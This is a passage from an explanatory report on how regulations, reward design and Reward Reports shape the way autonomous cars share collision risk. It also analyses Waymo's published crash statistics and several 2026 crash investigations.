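Here v is the closing speed, β is the deceleration assumed in the regulation (6 m/s²), ρ is the delay before braking begins (0.1 seconds) and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At 50 km/h, this gives 1.16 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.41 seconds, or about 19.5 metres. The rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before moving into the lane.

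The value of β also affects how risk is shared between a bus's passengers and other road users. For a bus with standing passengers, the regulation assumes gentle braking of 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in. At 50 km/h, the bus must avoid the collision only if it has more than 3.05 seconds before impact. When a pedestrian or cyclist is in danger, the assumed braking rises to 6 m/s². The regulation therefore requires the bus to brake hard enough that standing passengers may fall if a pedestrian or cyclist is at risk, but not if the people at risk are protected by another vehicle.

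Another rule covers pedestrians who step out from behind an obstruction. If the car cannot avoid hitting one, it must slow by at least 20 km/h before the impact. In the earlier example, a pedestrian appears from behind a van 8 metres ahead, and the car brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h, it hits the pedestrian at about 38 km/h, so it has not slowed enough. To meet the requirement, it must pass the van at a speed below about 40 km/h.

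The rule indirectly limits speed beside parked vehicles, but how strictly depends on a distance that the regulation doesn't specify. If the pedestrian appears 10.5 metres ahead, the same car meets the requirement at 50 km/h. Makers and authorities may take the distance from existing crash-avoidance tests, but they don't have to. A designer should record which distance the tests used, because a difference of 2.5 metres can determine whether the car needs to slow down for vans at all.

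The EU and British texts also require cars to obey traffic law. In RL, designers can best express this as a limit or a fixed check, because a large enough gain can outweigh a penalty for breaking the law.

### Turning a "careful and competent" driver into a test

British law already holds human drivers to a standard of careful and competent driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The UN regulation uses nearly the same words. The standard is higher than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Some respondents to the British government's consultations still thought it too low for a machine. Others feared that anything stricter would delay the cars' introduction, and one warned that overcautious cars could provoke aggressive driving by humans.

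The UK Government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it mainly because early deployments will be too small to provide enough data. For example, a footnote in the EU regulation suggests that makers could aim for no more than one death per 10 million hours of driving. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets this target. That would take a thousand cars, each driving ten hours a day, more than eight years.

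The British draft therefore defines the standard through behaviours that examiners can test before a car goes on sale, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. British agencies have adapted the assessment that examiners use for human drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more precise benchmark for automated lane-keeping: a driver good enough to train as an examiner.

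A designer can turn this into a simulation in which the car and a model of a careful driver face the same situation. The result may depend on when the test begins. Suppose the model driver takes 0.75 seconds to start braking, the car takes 0.2 seconds, and both brake at 8 m/s². If the test begins when the pedestrian appears 8 metres ahead, with both vehicles travelling at 50 km/h, the model driver hits the pedestrian at full speed before starting to brake. The car hits the pedestrian at 38 km/h, so it easily passes the test.

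If the test begins 100 metres earlier, a careful driver might see the parked vans and slow to 30 km/h. That driver would hit the pedestrian at 23 km/h, despite reacting more slowly than the car. A car that had kept to 50 km/h would fail. The longer test is fairer because anticipation is much of what makes a driver careful. It also fits the EU's requirement to anticipate pedestrians who may be hidden from view.

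Under the British draft, any human data used to judge whether a car travels safely should come from unimpaired, undistracted drivers who obey traffic rules. A car trained to imitate ordinary traffic, including drivers who speed, may therefore have learned from people who do not meet this standard.

### What the rules leave to the maker

The largest gap in these texts is that none specifies how much risk to a pedestrian is acceptable to save a passenger a few seconds, although the collision penalty depends on this. The EU's suggested limit caps total deaths but doesn't settle the trade-off. A fleet of 2,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would reach 10 million hours in 500 days, so the limit would allow about one death in that time. In the previous section's example, passing parked vans at 50 km/h instead of 40 caused one extra death every 1,000 days. A fleet that was otherwise safe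 enough could make that change and stay within the limit.

Makers also have to decide whether the number of people at risk matters, because no clause in the EU regulation determines whether a full bus counts as one road user or as forty people. The regulation seems to permit both a planner that minimises total risk and one that minimises the largest individual risk, since neither uses personal characteristics or puts occupants first. The two planners can still lead to different victims in the same situation.

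Makers face some limits even where no clause covers a choice. In the EU, the authority can refuse approval if it considers the overall risk unreasonable, and courts can apply ordinary liability and criminal law after a crash. But the maker chooses first, and an authority or court may never examine the choice. The United States leaves makers the most freedom, because no federal authority approves the design in advance.

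The definition of an unavoidable collision is also open to dispute. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* records a proposal to stop listing collisions as an example of failing to meet the UN requirements, because some are unavoidable, as when a hidden road user suddenly appears. This is legally reasonable, since a crash alone doesn't prove a defect. But exempting such collisions in the reward function would weaken the incentive to slow down beside parked vans. An investigator applying the exemption should ask whether a careful driver would have been going as fast. More detailed UN guidance was still in draft in 2026, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), and will be advisory only.

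### Whether anyone can enforce a rule on a trained network

A ban on weighing age is easier to enforce when a car uses an explicit risk-sharing rule than when its decisions come solely from millions of learned parameters, none of which is labelled "age". If designers used Evans and colleagues' valences to rank people by age, inspectors could read the ranking in a table. They could also read the reward function, the formula for harm and the instructions given to human raters.

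The objection is stronger when the weighting comes from training data. A network that imitates human drivers may learn to swerve more readily for a child, as they do, even if nobody programmed it to. The EU's list of inputs would not reveal this, because the entry for an end-to-end system might be just "camera images", and nobody can usefully describe how each pixel affects the steering. A maker could also argue from the ban's wording that a driving system does not "provide for" a weighting it picked up by accident. Designers should assume that the ban covers accidental weighting too, because the lack of intent does not reduce the harm to the person hit.

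An authority can test for such a weighting without understanding the network. In a simulated emergency, the car must endanger either a child on the left or an adult on the right. The tester then runs the emergency again with the two people swapped, so that each takes the other's position and movements. A car that ignores age should make the same manoeuvre both times. If the manoeuvre changes, the car has spared the same person both times.

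Suppose the car changes its manoeuvre in 160 of 2,000 such pairs. If it spares the child in 82 and the adult in 78, the changes are probably noise. If the figures are 140 and 20, chance is an implausible explanation, and the maker has to find out what the network is responding to. Researchers could run the same test for sex, skin colour or wheelchair use. They could check the clause on occupants by changing which party is inside the car while keeping each party's risk the same.

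These tests can miss failures. Simulated children may not look real enough for the network to respond as it would to real ones, and testers can only detect the effects of characteristics that someone thought to vary. Rare failures may also go undetected. Even if the car never changed its manoeuvre in 3,000 pairs, it could still do so in as many as one in 1,000.

Vague wording may hinder enforcement more than opaque neural networks do. An inspector can check whether swapping two people changes the car's choice, but has no similar test for whether a car "aimed" to reduce severity or whether an increase in risk was "disproportionate". The EU authority can already demand tests of any requirement in the regulation, including the ban on weighing personal characteristics. However, the regulation relies mostly on the maker's documents and targeted spot checks, and its listed test scenarios do not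 include swapping one person for another.

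## Documenting the design and checking it on the road

An authority that relies on the maker's documents needs to ask for a record of what the designers chose and why, and for separate evidence of how the car drives. The record is needed because a fleet that rarely crashes can still trade cyclists' safety for time at a rate that nobody outside the company has examined. Even if the reward function is well argued, training can fail, so the authority also needs the driving evidence.

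### What a Reward Report contains

Gilbert and colleagues propose that developers record their choices in a Reward Report, which *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops as a form of software documentation. The developers list the kinds of feedback the system learns from and the performance measures they considered. They explain why they chose its states, actions and rewards, and state in advance what would make them revise the report.

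The proposal builds on datasheets, which describe where a dataset came from, and model cards, which describe a finished model, including its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups. A model card for a robotaxi could give its collision rate with pedestrians by day and by night, but would not normally include the collision penalty or the reason for choosing that penalty over one ten times as large. Gilbert and colleagues think RL needs the extra document because its risks begin with the definition of the task, whereas the main risks of ordinary machine learning lie in a model's outputs.

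Designers also update a Reward Report after the system's release. They do this when the system performs differently from what they expected (e.g. robotaxis have more near misses with cyclists), when its surroundings change (e.g. a new tram line opens), or when the two affect each other (e.g. pedestrians avoid a junction because the cars don't respond to a wave).

Gilbert and colleagues want outsiders to be able to audit these reports and challenge them in court. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a clear statement that they accepted a known risk could become evidence against them, so a voluntary scheme would probably produce uninformative reports. Gilbert and colleagues recommend making the reports part of external oversight wherever RL systems could endanger people.

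Waymo, for example, may not have a single collision penalty to report. A company in that position could instead report a trade-off measured in simulation, such as how many seconds the car loses for a given reduction in risk to a pedestrian.

Several developers have published parts of what a Reward Report would contain, such as the Tartu group's coefficients and Nvidia's reward formula. Waymo has published detailed crash data and the criteria its software must meet before release. None of these publications gives the penalty for a collision along with the reason for choosing it and the name of whoever approved it.

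### A draft for a city robotaxi

The following draft is for an imaginary fleet that drives 100 million km a year in one city. Each car earns 1 unit of reward per kilometre and nothing while parked.

| Entry | Choice | Reason | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a collision | 430,000 units if it is likely to injure someone | Matches one injury crash per 430,000 km, the human average | Company safety board, after the transport authority checked the calculation |
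| Risk limit | 0.05 injury crashes per million km with pedestrians, and the same with cyclists | About a quarter of the human rate for pedestrians and a third for cyclists | City council, after public hearings |
| Risk-sharing rule | Lowest total risk within the limit; if every option ends in a collision, brake in lane | Counts vulnerability once, in the harm estimate, and avoids steering towards uninvolved people | City council, advised by a panel that includes pedestrians and cyclists |
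| End of a training drive | Ten seconds after a collision | The car must learn what to do after hitting someone | Chief engineer |
| Review | After ten pedestrian injury crashes in a year, a doubling of the fleet, or a move into a new district | Any of these could make the other entries out of date | Transport authority |

The penalty for an injury crash is based on Waymo's estimate that human drivers in the areas it serves have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one per 430,000 km. This penalty sets the indifference point at that rate. A reviewer could object that the "careful and competent" standard is stricter than the human average and requires a larger penalty.

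The reviewer can also convert the price into money. If the car averages 25 km/h and a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour (both invented figures), a kilometre is worth 80 cents and the price is $344,000. Among the police-reported crashes of human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), about one injury crash in 69 was fatal. At $11.6 million per death, deaths account for about $169,000 of the price, leaving $175,000 for the average non-fatal crash. That makes the price defensible for injury crashes in general, but probably too low for hitting a pedestrian, because a larger share of those collisions are fatal.

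The risk limit is useful only if someone can tell when the fleet exceeds it. A fleet at the limit of 0.05 per million km would injure pedestrians in an average of five crashes a year, and would reach the review threshold of ten such crashes by chance in about 3% of years. But a fleet with twice that crash rate would stay below the threshold in almost half of all years. The transport authority should therefore also monitor near misses and hard braking.

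The entry on ending a training drive matters because what a car does after a collision can affect how badly people are hurt. In 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which has since closed its driverless service. The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian and probably made the injuries worse. Many of the training setups in earlier sections end the drive at the moment of impact, so a driving policy trained that way gets no practice at what comes next. Whether this kind of training contributed to Cruise's accident is unknown, but a reviewer should ask how each training drive ends.

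An appendix should give the discount factor, any shaping rewards and the final multiplier on the risk limit, since all three affect how the car trades risk against progress.

### Tests before release

Before it releases new software, Waymo tests it by several methods and prepares a safety case. Three kinds of test matter most for collisions.

Engineers put the car into dangerous simulated scenes and vary the speeds, distances and visibility. They can repeat a situation thousands of times, even if a real car might meet it only once in a million miles. But the scenes depend on what somebody thought to include and how faithfully they modelled it. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its robotaxis drove past stopped school buses with flashing lights and extended stop arms. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA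 opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix. If NHTSA finds that the fix failed, Waymo's tests must have missed something about real school buses.

In a replay, engineers reconstruct a real crash and substitute the software for one of the drivers. Waymo did this with fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict. This is less impressive than it sounds, because replacing a driver who was speeding or drunk removes many of the causes. The software avoided 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver, who had to respond.

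The remaining 18% are the most relevant to risk-sharing, because in those runs the car failed to avoid a collision. The percentage doesn't show whom the car hit, how hard, or whether another manoeuvre would have endangered somebody else, so a reviewer should ask to see those runs first. Replays also come from human crashes, so they contain human mistakes and may never expose a mistake that only software would make.

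The third test compares the car with a model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger. Waymo calls this driver NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". It is a stricter comparison than the average driver, but it covers only how the driver responds to a conflict, not the anticipation that might have prevented it. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Because the model describes reaction times, it can't predict which of two people an attentive driver would endanger.

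### Waymo's record to June 2026

On 24 June, Waymo (2026) announced 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over more than 220 million miles driven up to the end of March, a figure that newspaper commentary has cited. By the end of June, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and the reduction was 95%.

Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It weights the human crash rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. For the any-injury comparison, it assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police. It counts its own crashes regardless of fault.

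| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injury | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injury | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges are 95% intervals that account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the figures for human drivers.

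The serious-injury count was three in March and still three in June, although human drivers would have had about eight more such crashes over the additional miles. The count for recent months may rise, because Waymo includes a crash in this row only after it obtains a police report that confirms the severity.

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* reports that this version found 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 82% fewer crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists. The percentages have hardly changed while the mileage has grown almost fivefold, so luck is unlikely to explain them. Another possible explanation is that Waymo's cars are newer than most. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tested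 this in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021.

The best outside check is by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. They read reports of 977 incidents involving driverless or supervised cars between 2021 and 2024, and kept the crashes on public roads that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same urban areas. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

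That is almost the same as Waymo's 82%, even though Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.49. They didn't adjust for unreported crashes or for busy districts, but they also excluded many of Waymo's minor crashes, which lowered Waymo's rate too. The agreement makes it less likely that a favourable choice of method produced the result.

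The IIHS data is much less reassuring about cyclists. Waymo had three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers. With so few crashes, the true rate could be from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's later data is stronger evidence that cyclists are safer, with nine injury crashes where 65 would be expected. A reviewer should still ask for an outside analysis of the newer miles, because the benchmark for cyclists depends heavily on which streets the cars use.

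Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to compare deaths separately. At the human rate in the IIHS study, its first 50 million miles would have involved only about one fatal crash, so having none proved little. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and Robinson's *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (November 2026) reported that the company had suspended driving on them after several incidents. Outsiders can't calculate a rate for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

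Figures like these can also help a city set its risk limit. Waymo's rate of pedestrian injury crashes works out to 0.016 per million km. The draft report's limit of 0.05 is about three times as high, and a council that knew this might ask for a stricter one.

### Who benefits from the reduction

The total could fall while one group faced more danger, as in the imaginary town where deaths fell but pedestrian deaths rose. According to Waymo's figures, this hasn't happened to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. Together they account for about 20% of the injury crashes expected with human drivers but only 13% of Waymo's.

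Waymo's airbag data suggests that people in other vehicles have benefited less than Waymo's own occupants, whose injuries the company doesn't publish separately. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car were 95% rarer than with human drivers. Crashes that set one off only in another vehicle, calculated by subtracting the first group from all airbag crashes, were about 55% rarer.

This doesn't mean Waymo shifts risk onto other drivers. In a rear-end crash, the car behind takes the impact at its front, where it is more likely to set off an airbag. In the IIHS data, the Waymo car was in front in 13 of 15 two-vehicle crashes of this kind. Drivers who follow too closely may fairly bear more of the risk they create. But a car that brakes harder than necessary also contributes to such crashes, so a reviewer should compare how sharply Waymo's cars and human drivers brake before they are hit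 from behind.

The figures for Waymo's own passengers are hard to interpret for another reason. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. Empty cars lower the injury rate per mile because nobody is inside to be hurt, but they don't make trips safer for passengers. To calculate the risk to passengers, researchers would need the miles driven with somebody on board, which Waymo doesn't publish.

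A car can also endanger people without touching them. If a Waymo car stops abruptly and a cyclist swerves into another vehicle, Waymo leaves the crash out of the comparison, because police data doesn't count vehicles that nobody hit. A crash does count if something hits a stationary Waymo car. In July 2026 in Miami Beach, another driver making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a Waymo car that had already stopped. Waymo reported it to NHTSA as a crash with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Leaving out crashes in which nobody hit the Waymo car is reasonable for comparing crash rates, but it hides one way a car could pass its risk to others.

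Even a large improvement for every group doesn't show that the designers shared risk fairly. Suppose the same fleet would have injured five cyclists instead of nine if each trip had taken four seconds longer. Both versions would be far safer than human drivers, so the comparison in the table could not show that the designers had accepted four more injuries to save four seconds per trip. A reviewer would have to compare the car's settings with alternatives. Designers can run those alternatives in simulation, and a Reward Report is the natural place to list the ones they rejected.

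Reviewers should also ask for injuries by role, age and district. US federal crash reports record only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt, so this information would have to come from the company or from a better reporting form.

### Collisions that left little time

Before drawing conclusions from a crash, investigators have to establish whether a person or the software was driving. Late on 27 June 2026, a Waymo car on the Old Kent Road in London left a queue of traffic to turn right and hit an oncoming motorcycle at low speed. The motorcyclist could stand and walk afterwards. Waymo told O'Malley (2026), who writes the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*, that one of its staff had been driving manually. O'Malley understands that the software had driven the car along the road until the human took over in the stationary queue. Many people online took a photograph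 of the scene as proof that self-driving cars are dangerous.

The collision is therefore no evidence of how the software would have chosen. A similar crash in the United States might still enter the federal data, which covers crashes within 30 seconds of the automation being active. Teoh and colleagues excluded 107 of their 977 incidents because they found that the automation was not driving.

A crash in Los Angeles in September 2026 is more informative. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, which appears in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a speeding SUV crossed a junction and three lanes of traffic towards the Waymo car. The Waymo car began to slow down, but the two collided head-on. The impact pushed the Waymo car back into a streetlight, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries.

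This resembles Davnall's exception to the braking rule, in which a vehicle is coming head-on and braking barely reduces the closing speed. To use invented figures, if the SUV was travelling at 90 km/h and the Waymo car slowed from 40 to 15 km/h, the closing speed would have fallen only from 130 to 105 km/h. A human driver might also have braked, or might have steered onto the pavement. Steering away would have been better if there was time and the pavement was empty, but much worse if somebody was walking there.

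The report gives no speeds or times, and doesn't mention whether anyone was in the Waymo car or on the pavement. It describes the car's movements but not the alternatives. Investigators would need the planner's log to learn whether the planner evaluated leaving the lane, what risk it estimated for each person, and whether it ran out of time. If the log contains only the path the car followed, they could rerun the recorded scene in simulation, once with a pedestrian on the pavement and once without. Different manoeuvres in the two runs would suggest that the car takes bystanders into account.

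In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened an investigation. An attentive human driving at the same speed might well have braked later and hit the child harder, but a human who expected children to run out near a school might have been driving more slowly and stopped in time. The investigators therefore need to examine what the car did before the emergency as well as how it reacted in the last second.

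They could also try to find out why the car chose its speed. Suppose that the car in the draft Reward Report drives past 50 metres of parked cars outside a school at 27 km/h, when it could have slowed to 15. Slowing would have taken 5.3 seconds longer. At the car's average speed of 25 km/h that is 37 metres of progress, worth 0.037 units. Leaving the separate risk limit aside, the car should have slowed if doing so reduced the probability of injuring someone by more than

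0.037 ÷ 430,000 ≈ 1 in 12 million

Investigators can compare this threshold with the car's own estimate of how much slowing would have reduced the risk. If the estimate was above the threshold and the car kept its speed, the driving policy did not follow its reward function, and investigators should look for a fault in training. If the estimate was below the threshold, they should check it against records of how often children run out near schools. An estimate that is far too low suggests a fault in perception or prediction. If the estimate was about right, the car did what its designers specified, and anyone who thinks it should have slowed is objecting to the penalty they set for a collision.

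This method needs a published penalty for risk and a car that estimates risk explicitly, as Li and Okhrin's does. An end-to-end network may provide neither. In that case, investigators can repeat the car's approach in simulation with changes to the scene, such as removing the parked cars or adding children on the pavement. If the car passes an empty kerb and a crowd of children at the same speed, it hasn't learned to anticipate them. The test would not show whether the designers set the penalty too low or the training data contained too few schools, so investigators would also need the designers' record of what they rewarded and why.
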